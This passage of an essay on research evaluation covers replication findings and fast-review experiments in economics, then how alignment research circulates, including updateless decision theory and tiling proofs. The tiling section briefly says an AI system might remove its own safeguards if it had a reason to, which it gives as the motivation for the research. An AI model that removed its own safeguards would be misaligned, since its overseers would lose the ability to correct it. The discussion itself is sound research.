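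The bunching was already there when authors first submitted their papers. Editors were more likely to desk-reject papers with marginally significant results, while referees tended to favour significant ones. Overall, peer review had little effect on the distribution of results. On this one point, then, a reader who waits for the journal version gains very little over one who reads the working paper. (The study covers one journal, and referees may improve papers in ways that don't show up in test statistics.)

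Since 2019 the American Economic Association's data editor has checked data and code before publication, rerunning the code where possible and comparing the output with the paper. This catches missing files, broken programs and copying errors. It wouldn't necessarily have caught Reinhart and Rogoff's main error, because their spreadsheet did produce roughly the number they printed. A checker would have had to read the formula and notice that it stopped five rows early. But the check would have put the spreadsheet online for others to inspect.

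Disclosure rules seem to make results easier to reproduce. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues organised more than 700 reviewers to test nearly 500 articles from the business journal *Management Science*, which tightened its disclosure rules in 2019. Under the new rules, reviewers could fully or largely reproduce more than 95 percent of articles when they had the data and necessary software. If articles with inaccessible data count as failures, the share falls to 68 percent. Before the change, only 12 percent of articles came with replication materials, and reviewers could reproduce 55 percent of those.

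A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85 percent were fully reproducible from the authors' data and code, but about a quarter contained coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a missing software package. The researchers then ran about 5,500 alternative analyses, with changes such as a different sample or set of control variables, and about 70 percent supported the original result.

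These papers had all passed peer review, so an error like the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet isn't a freak event or limited to unrefereed work. Many of the errors presumably made little difference to the conclusions, but it is unrealistic to expect a published article to be free of mistakes.

There is less evidence on fraud. In a survey Romero describes, 3 percent of economists admitted fabricating some data. The true figure could be higher, since people may not confess even anonymously. But a referee who suspected every author would waste a lot of time on honest ones.

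Journals don't always do a good job of correcting published mistakes, either. *She sent a letter pointing out problems with a published article* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes how Claudia Troccoli, a PhD student, found a major statistical error in a paper in a top economics journal. The reviewers agreed with her, but the journal didn't publish her comment. Even a published correction may reach few readers. The University of Stirling's *Market failure in the marketplace of ideas* describes research showing that comments in the *American Economic Review* are cited far less than the papers they correct, even when the original authors concede that the comment weakens their conclusions.

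### Did open circulation help or hurt?

The two cases can be read as showing that openness worked. Herndon and Elkan were outsiders whom an editor would probably not have chosen as referees, but they could check the claims because the papers were public. The critique of Reinhart and Rogoff spread quickly because it was also a working paper. On this view, keeping both papers private until a journal accepted them would have hidden their faults as well as their findings.

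Both cases may also show that people acted on claims nobody had a duty to check. The papers came out through the NBER, the conference issue and arXiv without ordinary refereeing. Acemoglu and Autor advised Toner-Rodgers, but according to Dugan and Lahart the department assumed a high level of trust. Anyone who relied on the papers could reasonably think that someone better placed had looked at the data. Herndon and Elkan happened to be curious, and a less famous paper might never have attracted anyone like them.

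Both readings are largely right, but the second matters more for legislators and journalists, who usually can't judge a working paper themselves. Slower circulation would have protected them mainly by delaying the claims by a couple of years, and the reproduction evidence suggests that many errors would have remained after the delay.

Posting data and code with the working paper would have helped in the first case, and some services now pay experts to evaluate working papers in public. The second case needed someone to verify where the data came from, and a quick way to warn readers of a serious doubt. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* suggests that comments on arXiv could have provided that warning, because a materials scientist could have used them to alert the economists discussing the paper. Anonymous or careless accusations could also damage honest researchers, so a comment section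 would need moderators. But someone could have asked a specific question the day the paper was posted, such as which US company employs this many materials scientists, without accusing anyone.

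## Faster review: Economic Inquiry, Covid Economics and the Unjournal

Economists have tried several ways to judge a paper in less than two years. Some journals now ask for fewer revisions or none, some pay referees to hurry, and some reuse another journal's reports. During the Covid pandemic, a research network vetted papers within days, and a non-profit now commissions public reviews without running a journal.

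### The no-revisions option

Preston McAfee spent nine years as a coeditor of the *American Economic Review* and had revised some of his own papers four or five times. He blamed the papers until he read Ellison's study of the slowdown and learned that the whole profession was revising more. In *Edifying Editing*, McAfee explains that he thinks the first revision generally improves a paper and later ones generally make it worse, because referees push the author towards the paper they would have written. Referees who have asked for a revision also feel obliged to recommend acceptance. He once told an author to go back to an earlier version because a referee had muddled a clear argument.

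In 2007 McAfee agreed to edit *Economic Inquiry*, a general economics journal well below the top five, on condition that he could experiment with its policies. He thought a top journal had too much to lose from an experiment, and a new journal would attract too few good papers for the results to be informative.

From that July, authors could choose to submit under "no revisions". The editor asks referees whether the journal should publish the paper as it stands or reject it, and then has to do one or the other. Authors whose papers are accepted can ignore the referees' comments, but by the time McAfee wrote about the policy, all of them had made changes.

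The drawback is that an editor may reject a paper that one good revision would have saved. McAfee counted at least a dozen rejected papers that would clearly have received a revise and resubmit under the normal rules, and half a dozen accepted ones that would have. Editors therefore rejected borderline papers about twice as often as they accepted them. He advised against the option for inexperienced authors and for anyone whose thesis was so new that they would need to discuss it with the referees to convince them.

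About 20 percent of submissions used the no-revisions option. The current editor, Tim Salmon, has kept it but writes in his *Editor's Statement* that he wouldn't suggest it to many authors, again because papers that needed one revision get rejected. The journal has also made its regular process more like the fast one. According to Economic Inquiry's *Journal Policies*, the editors aim to make a first decision within 60 days, request a revision only if they can see a clear path to publication, and typically stop after two rounds. At least one other journal, the *Journal of Labor Research*, has adopted the no-revisions option, according to Economic Inquiry's *No Revisions Policy*.

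### Did the unrevised papers do worse?

*Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive (at the Margin)?* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2019) tests whether skipping revisions did any harm by comparing 829 articles that *Economic Inquiry* published between 2009 and 2018. Authors had submitted 160 of them under the no-revisions option and 669 the regular way. The journal accepted similar shares of the two types of submission, 15.9 percent of those under no revisions and 14.9 percent of the regular ones.

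The typical accepted paper waited 97 days for a first decision on either track. On the no-revisions track that decision was final, and nine in ten accepted papers were accepted within seven months. On the regular track, one accepted paper in ten took 17 months or more to be accepted.

The average article received only 1.25 citations a year. The table shows how many more or fewer citations the no-revisions articles received than regular articles that went through more than one round of refereeing. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

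| Method | Difference in citations a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +0.6 | +0.3 to +1.0 |
| Adjusted for authors, topic, length and editor | +0.4 | +0.1 to +0.7 |
| Instrument, no adjustment | +2.6 | +0.8 to +4.4 |
| Instrument, same adjustments | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.3 |

Going by the first two rows, the unrevised articles did slightly better. But authors chose their own track, and those who chose no revisions were better known. The most-cited author on each no-revisions article averaged 508 citations in the previous six years, compared with 337 on the regular track. Authors may also have saved the option for papers they thought were already in good shape. McAfee's count suggests they did, because the journal accepted as many papers under the no-revisions rule even though it is harsher on borderline papers.

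For the last two rows, the researchers tried to deal with this with an instrument, meaning something that affects the choice of track but has no other effect on citations. They used the authors' career stage. A paper had about a 25 percent chance of being submitted under no revisions if one of its authors was five to ten years past the PhD, when many economists face a tenure or promotion decision, and about 15 percent otherwise. If economists at that stage write papers as citable as everyone else's, any difference in their citations should come from the track.

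The instrument can't support much of a conclusion. The estimate ranges from +2.6 to −2.0 citations a year depending on the adjustments, and an average article that gets only 1.25 a year can't lose two. According to the 2019 working paper's abstract, the finding of no difference holds after accounting for authors' choices. In the 2024 journal version of *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand and colleagues mention a similar analysis only in a footnote, where they call the instrument "quite weak" and are unsure what to conclude from it.

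Another problem, which even a perfect instrument for the choice of track wouldn't solve, is that the study includes only papers the journal accepted. Suppose the journal publishes papers that score at least 7 out of 10. One author submits a paper worth 7 on the no-revisions track and gets in. Another submits a paper worth 5 the regular way, raises it to 7 in two revisions and also gets in. The two articles then receive the same number of citations, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that revising achieved nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out.

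Some authors on the no-revisions track had probably already revised their papers before submitting them to *Economic Inquiry*. In a survey of the journal's authors, about three-quarters of the papers on each track had already received at least one referee report from another journal. The no-revisions papers had received slightly more reports, 3.6 on average compared with 3.0.

The study still gives an editor good reason to offer the fast track as an option, since articles submitted this way didn't make the journal any less cited. It doesn't show what would happen if a journal required it for everyone. A journal could learn more by encouraging a random half of its authors to choose the fast track, an idea Hadavand and colleagues raise, and then following all the papers, including those it rejects.

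### Short papers and second-hand reports

*American Economic Review: Insights*, which accepts papers in about four months, also relies on quick decisions, but it publishes only short papers. Its 64 articles from 2020 and 2021 averaged 17 pages. Hadavand and colleagues point out that this is longer than the average *American Economic Review* article before the late 1990s. After acceptance, the articles waited more than ten months to appear in an issue, but this delay matters less than the wait for acceptance.

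The journal probably isn't a model for every paper. 17 pages are enough for one clean result, but an author who has built a new dataset may need 50. When Hadavand and colleagues wrote, it was also too early to say whether the journal's articles would attract as much attention as those in the top five journals.

An easier change is to pass referee reports from one journal to the next. When a leading journal rejects a paper as not interesting enough, a less selective journal may still be able to use the reports. Of the 80 articles that the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published in 2020 and 2021, 26 had been submitted with earlier reports, nearly all from the *American Economic Review*. These took 10 months on average from submission to acceptance, compared with 15 for the rest.

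The five-month gap is larger than the real benefit, because authors are more likely to enclose fairly positive reports, and papers with positive reports would have moved faster anyway. The 10 months also exclude the time the paper spent at the journal that rejected it. But the arrangement takes almost no extra work, and it reduces the chance that new referees will want something completely different.

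Sometimes an editor unknowingly asks a referee who has already reviewed the paper for another journal. Many referees then decline so that the author gets a fresh chance, a practice McAfee considers wildly inefficient. A referee who knows the paper can review it quickly and tell the editor whether the author fixed the earlier problems.

### Paying referees to hurry

Hadavand and colleagues estimate that economists write as many as 300,000 referee reports a year. At five hours per report and $35 an hour, that comes to more than $50 million. Journals get most of this work free or for a token fee, so they have little leverage over late referees. According to McAfee, an editor who hasn't received a report after three months can expect to wait another year for it.

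The best evidence on how to speed up referees comes from an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees to four groups.

| Group | Deadline | Incentive | Median time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Six weeks | None | 48 days |
| Short deadline | Four weeks | None | 36 days |
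| Cash | Four weeks | $100 for meeting the deadline | 28 days |
| Publicity | Six weeks | The journal would post referees' times publicly | Slightly under 48 days |

Asking for the report two weeks earlier saved 12 days, although nothing happened to referees who missed the deadline. The $100 payment saved another eight days. Tenured professors responded less than others to the deadline and the money, and more to the prospect of having their review times posted.

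Paying referees didn't stop them from doing the work for free later, which is one worry about paying people for a favour. After the payments ended, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the short deadline. The treatments also had little effect on whether people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports, which the researchers judged mainly by whether editors followed the recommendations.

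Hadavand and colleagues are more sceptical about paying referees. Citing an earlier study by Hamermesh, they argue that payment only gets a few late reports in before the deadline. The randomised trial found a similar pattern, with most of the effect of cash coming in the last week before the deadline. But the median report arrived eight days earlier, so the cash sped up many more than a few reports.

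If a paper takes two years and goes to referees three times, cutting 20 days from each round saves only two months. Authors have the paper for more of those two years than journals do, and paying referees won't speed up authors. Still, a new deadline costs nothing, and an author facing a tenure decision would welcome the two months.

McAfee also saved time by reading each report when it arrived. About half the time, he felt able to reject a paper after one negative review instead of waiting another two or three months for the second. Hadavand and colleagues also suggest that editors replace any referee who takes longer than three months.

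Medical and biology journals have tested larger payments, and the results depend on what the journal pays for. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* describes a trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, which alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations and ones offering $250 for a review. According to CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?*, 50 percent of the people offered payment completed a review, compared with 42 percent of the others, but the reviews came in only about a day sooner. This isn't too surprising, since the payment didn't depend on speed.

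*Biology Open* signed up a pool of reviewers in advance and paid them £220 per manuscript, but only if they finished on time and the editors thought the review was good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days. The journal didn't assign papers at random, and part of the gain must come from not having to search for willing reviewers. An economics referee reading a 60-page paper and its appendices probably couldn't finish in five days, but the same contract with a three-week deadline seems feasible.

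### Covid Economics

In March 2020 governments were closing large parts of their economies, and advice that arrived in 2022 would have come too late. The research network CEPR responded by launching *Covid Economics: Vetted and Real-Time Papers*.

Authors submitted papers to *Covid Economics* online, preferably of about 5,000 words. Members of a large editorial board, recruited to cover every field of economics, read each paper and accepted or rejected it within 48 hours, according to VoxEU's *New CEPR Publication*. Authors received an email from the editor, Charles Wyplosz, but no referee reports, and they could not resubmit. CEPR published an issue whenever enough accepted papers had built up.

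The first issue, with six papers, appeared on 5 April 2020 and the fourteenth on 6 May, according to Conversable Economist's *A New Real-Time Journal* (2020). A new issue therefore came out every two or three days. The editors received 60 submissions in the first two weeks, according to the Economics Observatory. A later description of Covid Economics gives five days for the decision and a few more for the paper to appear online, so the editors seem to have found 48 hours hard to sustain. They took submissions until June 2021.

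Journals normally refuse papers that have already been published, so most economists wouldn't have sent good work to *Covid Economics* if it had counted as a publication. CEPR therefore classed everything in it as a preprint, with the same standing as a CEPR or NBER working paper. Authors kept their copyright, and each issue listed journals that had agreed to consider the papers later, usually in revised form. An author could get a paper to policymakers in April and submit it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May.

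*Covid Economics* was closer to a working paper series than to the very fast journal it resembled. Unlike the NBER, CEPR had its editors judge each paper on its merits, so an unknown author with a good paper had a chance.

The editors could do only limited checks in two days. An experienced editor can tell fairly quickly whether a question matters and whether a method is sensible, and can reject a paper with an obvious blunder. Nobody can rerun the code or collect the data again in that time. The editors would probably have missed an error like the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

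There was some risk that readers would think the vetting was more thorough than it was. CEPR chose the words "vetted", rather than "refereed", and "papers" to distinguish the series from professional journals. But within weeks Conversable Economist, a blog by a close follower of economics, called it a "new journal", and a hurried journalist could easily have made the same mistake. A statement on the first page of each paper of what the editors had checked might have helped more than a careful title.

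The scheme also depended on an emergency. Economists dropped other work to write the papers, and presumably to read them. An editorial board might not keep answering within 48 hours for years if the papers were on less urgent subjects, such as the minimum wage.

### The Unjournal

The Unjournal, a non-profit founded in 2023 by the economist David Reinstein, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, and publishes their evaluations. It doesn't accept, reject or publish the papers themselves.

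The Unjournal has specialists in each field who look for papers that could affect important decisions, for example about global health or animal welfare. A manager recruits evaluators, usually two, who write reports much like a referee's. They also rate the paper on several scales, give a range to show how uncertain they are, and say what tier of journal it deserves. An evaluator might put a paper at the 70th percentile overall and be fairly confident that it belongs between the 55th and the 85th. The authors can reply, the evaluators can change their minds, and the manager writes a summary. The Unjournal publishes all of this online.

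A rating with a range is more informative than a journal's decision. A dean can learn from an acceptance that the paper met the journal's standard, but not by how much or whether the referees agreed. If one public evaluation puts a paper at the 80th percentile and another puts it at the 40th, readers can see that experts disagree, and the reports should explain why.

The Unjournal has completed more than 55 of these packages. According to its *Grant Proposal*, each costs about $1,700, of which the two evaluators get $350 to $450 each. The rest goes on management, overheads and incentives for authors. At the target rate of about $50 an hour, each evaluator's fee covers seven to nine hours of work, somewhat more than the five hours that Hadavand and colleagues assume for a referee report.

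Fifty-five papers is less than two weeks' output from the NBER alone. Evaluating all of the roughly 1,600 papers the NBER now issues each year would cost about $2.7 million. That is far less than the $50 million worth of time economists already spend on refereeing, but somebody would have to pay it in cash and find evaluators for more than 3,000 evaluations a year. The Unjournal depends on grants, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and says that without more grants it would have to rely largely on volunteers.

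The Unjournal's best example of influence concerns clean water. GiveWell, which recommends charities for their cost-effectiveness, has supported more than $145 million in grants for water quality. A 2022 analysis by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues, which no journal had published, strongly influenced those grants. The Unjournal's evaluators found the analysis useful but raised substantial problems with how it combined studies and estimated costs. Kremer and his colleagues replied in detail and adopted many of the suggestions in a revised version. GiveWell said the exchange was useful and ended up more confident in chlorination. This is the Unjournal's own account, and GiveWell kept funding the same thing. But the review was easily worth $1,700, because it might have shown a large grant programme to be a mistake.

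Authors get detailed comments from paid experts, and they can show readers an outside assessment years before a journal decides. They can still submit the paper to a journal. The risk is that a poor rating from the Unjournal stays online, where the next referee or a hiring committee can find it, whereas journals reject papers in private. Someone about to go on the job market with one paper has much more to lose from a single harsh evaluator than a tenured professor does, even with a right of reply.

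### Can AI do the evaluations?

The Unjournal's archive also lets researchers compare AI reviewers with human ones. In early work, the Unjournal's researchers had GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model no longer among the leading ones, evaluate 55 papers that at least two people had already evaluated. The correlation between the AI's ratings and the human ratings was between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the criterion.

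One set of ratings therefore accounts for 16 to 36 percent of the variation in the other. Whether this is good depends on how well two human experts agree with each other. If the correlation between their ratings is also about 0.5, the AI agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

Human experts rated a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, while the AI rated it at the 87th. For a study of child development, the AI found only 40 percent of the main human criticisms. It concentrated on the statistics of combining studies, while the humans asked whether a standard questionnaire measured the right thing in India.

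Even these percentages are shaky, because the researchers used another AI model to decide which criticisms matched. For a forecast of cultured meat production, that model matched seven of the eight main human criticisms to ones from the AI reviewer. The researchers checked and found that one of the seven, which the model had scored as 90 percent agreement, was a false match. The human evaluators had found a unit conversion error, while the AI reviewer had criticized the wording of a question on the cost of amino acids, a flaw the authors had already admitted.

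If AI evaluations proved reliable, the Unjournal thinks the cost of a package could fall to about $400, with people still choosing the papers and overseeing the results. A newer model may well agree with the experts more often, but agreement is an imperfect measure because an AI would score lower for catching a real error that both evaluators missed. A better test would be to give human and AI reviewers papers with known mistakes, such as those found by replication projects, and see which reviewers find them.

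Journals are more cautious about AI. The American Economic Association expects referees to base their reports on their own careful reading. Referees must disclose any use of AI and may use only tools that are guaranteed not to train models on the manuscript. The restriction on tools is meant to protect manuscripts, so it would matter less for the Unjournal, which works with papers that anyone can already download.

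### Will committees count it?

The main objection to the Unjournal is that its ratings won't get an economist tenure. Committees that heavily discount even a revise and resubmit are unlikely to give more weight to a rating from a small non-profit that a dean has never heard of. If ratings don't count, ambitious young economists will still need to publish in journals, and public evaluation will only add to their work and risk.

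The Unjournal argues that the present system is an "inferior equilibrium". Committees don't count public evaluations because few good papers have them, so authors don't seek them. The Unjournal pays evaluators partly because somebody has to go first. Its journal-tier ratings also put evaluations in terms that committees already use. In the meantime, the evaluations are useful to people who don't care about tenure, such as foundation staff deciding where to send money.

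The objection seems right about careers, at least for now. Paying evaluators gives experts a reason to write reviews, but it doesn't give a committee any reason to read them. The reply is stronger about funders, who need to know whether a result is sound and gain nothing from waiting for a journal to accept the paper. This suggests that public evaluation will spread first among tenured economists and research organisations outside universities.

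The tier ratings could eventually persuade some committees. Suppose most of the papers that evaluators rate in 2026 as deserving a top five journal have been published in one by 2030. A department could then treat a new rating as an early and fairly reliable forecast of where a paper will be published. If the ratings predicted very little, the committees would have been right to ignore them, unless the journals had misjudged the papers.

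A department could try this without changing its principles, because it already asks outside experts to write confidential letters about every tenure candidate. If a candidate had three good papers stuck in review, the department could commission public evaluations of all three for about $5,100, which is very little compared with the cost of tenuring the wrong person.

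## Alignment research today: forum posts, preprints and conference papers

Alignment researchers post their work on forums, their employers' websites and arXiv, and send some papers to machine learning conferences. They don't depend on journals to reach each other, partly because the field had no journal of its own as recently as April 2025.

### Where the work appears

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The team behind LessWrong, a broader discussion site, runs the Alignment Forum. Every post also appears on LessWrong, where people outside the field can comment.

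AI companies and research institutes also publish on their own websites. OpenAI and DeepMind's safety researchers already had blogs for this when the Forum opened. These reports range from short notes to long technical studies, and no outsider has to approve them.

Researchers mostly use arXiv and the machine learning conferences for formal papers. The conferences referee papers, so they do much of the certification that journals do in economics. AAAI (2025), a large general conference, had a special track on alignment that filled a 586-page volume, and AAAI (2026) had the track again. Workshops are smaller and less formal. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes one held just before the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025, whose organisers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University.

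Mathematical alignment work has its own conference, ILIAD, which began in 2024. The third, in Berkeley in August 2026, was planned for 150 to 200 people, according to *Announcing ILIADIII Aeneid*. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) explain that they started publishing papers from the conference because they think academic conferences and journals suit experiments on current models but still offer no good venue for conceptual, mathematical and long-term alignment research. Much of that research stays on the forums.

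### The case for reviewing in public

The Forum's founders wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or journal. With the internet, they thought a forum could review work faster and more comprehensively, and help the field develop good standards. The Forum's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, repeats the argument and treats readers' ratings as a kind of peer review. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, takes a similar view in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*.

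The founders were clearly right about speed, since comments can arrive within hours. The comments also come from whoever finds a post interesting, whereas an editor has to guess who will be interested.

They were less clearly right about thoroughness. The people now setting up an alignment journal say that feedback on the forums is extremely uneven, and that often only the most popular work gets deep expert review. By 2021 the Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 4.5 per post. If a tenth of the posts attracted half of the comments, the rest got an average of 2.5 each, and some of those may only have thanked the author.

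One commenter on Dai's post, who described themselves as near the top of the LessWrong community, wrote that posting something and getting no response "feels very discouraging to me". If even well-known contributors sometimes get no response, a newcomer with a ten-page proof can't count on a careful reader. A journal editor, by contrast, has to find referees even for a dull paper if it passes the initial screening.

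Some researchers also complain that commenters argue about whether a project is worth doing and rarely check its details. More detailed feedback often stays private. One researcher who gives authors a lot of private feedback estimated that writing it for the public would take maybe ten times as much work, because readers' backgrounds vary so much. Private reviews help authors, but later readers can't tell that anyone checked the work.

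### Forum posts and working papers

A forum post and an economics working paper both reach readers before any formal review, but they are quite different documents.

| | NBER working paper | Alignment Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Who can post directly | More than 1,900 affiliates | 50 to 100 members, as of 2021 |
| How an outsider gets in | With an affiliated coauthor | By submitting the post, or if a member promotes it from LessWrong |
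| Checks before release | Disclosure and policy recommendations | None for members; a decision on suitability for others |
| Expected content | A complete paper | Anything from one idea to a complete paper |
| Usual next step | Submission to a journal | Comments, and perhaps another post |

The Forum is stricter than the NBER about who can post freely. Several existing members normally have to be excited about someone's work before that person can join, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. But the Forum is more open to individual posts by outsiders. Moderators promise to decide on a submission within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever they decide.

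The guide sets a low bar for completeness. If a researcher would mention a thought to a colleague in the lab or to someone at a workshop, it is welcome on the Forum. An economist would try out a thought like that in a seminar or over lunch, long before writing a working paper.

The closest thing to a working paper in alignment is therefore an arXiv preprint, usually a complete paper intended for a conference. The Forum adds an earlier stage, and authors can stop there. Nobody expects every post to become a paper, and many posts, such as summaries of other people's research or arguments about strategy, probably shouldn't.

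### Updateless decision theory: the posts

Updateless decision theory (UDT) developed considerably through forum posts alone, beginning with Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then chooses the best action. A UDT agent instead does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

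The two approaches disagree about a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

UDT recommends paying, even though paying now looks like a pure loss. Judged from before the flip, someone who would pay ends up with $5,050 on average (nothing on heads, $10,100 on tails), while someone who would refuse ends up with $100.

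Dai imagined an agent that knows its own program and considers each output it could give. For an output Y, the agent assigns a probability P_Y(E) to each possible history of the world, E. It then chooses the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where U(E) is how much the agent values that history.

The difficult part is P_Y, because the agent has to work out how its output affects everything that logically depends on it, including the predictor's model of the agent. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would somehow do this, and said that the problem was unsolved.

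Dai found a flaw in the first version and posted a fix in February 2010. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the flaw with an agent that presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

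The original version, UDT 1.0, considers each press separately. If the agent thinks it has probability p of pressing red the other time, red is worth 5p dollars and green is worth 10(1 − p). It prefers red whenever p is above two-thirds, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, and picks green both times.

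Other people then tried to clarify the theory. In May 2010 a newcomer wrote *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* because they worried that readers would miss a fairly simple mathematical lesson amid the talk about AI. McAllister's *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) set out the revised version in a few pages of formal notation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that searches for mathematical proofs of how much utility each policy would produce.

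Even so, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that UDT was "never fully mathematically formalized". This doesn't really contradict the earlier write-ups. McAllister's formula, for example, is exact, but the user still has to supply the probability of each history under each policy.

### Updateless decision theory: the proofs

In March 2025 Demski and colleagues published what they believed was the first tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT). A decision theory tiles if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. This matters for safety because an AI system might remove its own safeguards if it had a reason to. UDT agents already do what they would have committed to, so they shouldn't need to modify themselves, but nobody had published a proof.

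The proof that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself takes only a few lines. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. Under a second policy, the robot only pretends to rewire itself and still presses green tomorrow. The researchers assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. The two policies look the same from the outside, so they must be equally good. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself.

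The researchers don't find this result very satisfying. A real AI system would have to trust later versions of itself whose decisions it can't predict, but an agent using UDT 1.1 never has to, because it chooses everything in one enormous calculation.

UDT 1.0 makes its decisions one at a time, which is more realistic, but its theorem needs a second assumption. If another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the action the agent would take. The button example violates this assumption. Pressing green both times is the better policy, but pressing green looks like a mistake to an agent that expects to press red the other time. The theorem holds once such cases are excluded, though the researchers admit that excluding them largely assumes the trust they wanted to explain.

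Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, appeared in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. The first paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always worked, whereas in the second any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, as Demski explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a forum post from January 2026. The second paper proves, roughly, that in fair problems a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it expects to follow its own advice, and gives conditions under which this expectation would be correct. One of its reviewers, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, but thought the definition of a fair problem could be useful more widely.

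Forum readers who liked UDT had long suspected that it was stable in this sense. The formal papers listed the assumptions behind that belief. If a sceptic now disputes one of them, such as the assumption about individual actions, readers can see which theorem depends on it. The results are still modest. Demski and colleagues call those in the first paper "mathematical sketches", so a formal paper isn't necessarily more finished than a post.

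### Why the proofs took more than 15 years

An economist typically waits about two years after submitting a finished paper. For most of the time between Dai's post and the 2025 theorem, nobody had written a paper to submit, so a faster journal would have saved a few months at most.

Some of the delay was due to the difficulty of the mathematics. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that reason by formal proof, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for such an agent to trust its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he didn't prove that they tile. Researchers also had to find ways for probabilistic agents to represent themselves.

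Difficulty can't easily explain the whole gap, since the first theorem has such a short proof, although finding the right definitions may have been harder than proving anything with them. *Seeking Collaborators*, in which Demski advertised for help before a part-time research programme in early 2025, suggests some ordinary reasons. Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still did. Many results and ideas were unpublished, and Demski had no funding for the project. Demski also suspected that people who expected powerful AI soon were put off by research so far from practical use.

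There was also little reward for writing the paper. The people most interested in UDT had already read the posts, and an independent researcher has no tenure committee asking for publications. The new ILIAD conference seems to have helped, since Demski drafted *Understanding Trust* for its first meeting in 2024. Two of the four people Demski then mentored in the research programme became coauthors.

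Academic philosophers have written about cohesive decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory (UDT), so the subject wasn't too strange for academia. Their theory doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm in the way Wei Dai did, however.

Demski kept posting on the forums after publishing the two papers. *Coherent Care*, a post from February 2026, began as an attempt to settle on the next theorem and became an argument aimed at friends who still doubted UDT. One reader replied that Demski had set up a standard puzzle incorrectly. That is useful to hear before building a theorem on the puzzle, and a referee could have said it only after Demski had written the paper.

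### What helps researchers get hired and funded

Alignment research doesn't seem to have a counterpart to Heckman and Moktan's study of tenure, so it is hard to say how much a post or a paper helps someone's career. The evidence is mostly individual cases and the rules of particular programmes.

Demski's case suggests that some funders will pay for research without waiting for journal articles. Grants and donations covered Demski's work in 2025 and 2026. In a January 2026 update, prompted by the funding platform Manifund, Demski reported on two conference papers, recordings of research meetings and a month of daily blog posts. Demski called the month of posts a big success and the second paper an incremental improvement. But Demski was already well known as a coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, one of the Forum's recommended introductions to the field, and funders might want more evidence from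 a researcher they don't know.

Researchers who are unknown in the field can use posts to show what they can do. According to the Forum's guide, the best route to membership is to post a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong and join the discussions there. Training programmes such as MATS, where Demski is also a mentor, pair newcomers with established researchers. A mentor can read an applicant's posts in an afternoon, much as an economics department reads a job market paper. But a mentor who only has time to skim applications might well prefer a conference acceptance.

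The new journal's founders argue that formal publications matter more outside the field than within it. They say universities generally regard feedback on forums and preprints as informal, and even a workshop paper often does little for an academic career. They also say people who explain AI risks to the public tend to prefer peer-reviewed research. The founders have an interest in saying so, but their view fits how universities treat informal work in economics.

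Reputation is also a problem. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that some academics consider alignment work sloppy and think its authors ignore earlier research and repeat what has already been done. Some alignment researchers consider academia slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The two editors see substantial truth in many of these complaints. Peer review could help with at least one of them, the neglect of earlier research, because a referee can insist that the author read it.

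A researcher who plans to stay at an AI company or live on grants may therefore gain little from turning a good post into a paper, but one who wants a university job probably needs to write the paper.

### Two years is nearly seven doublings

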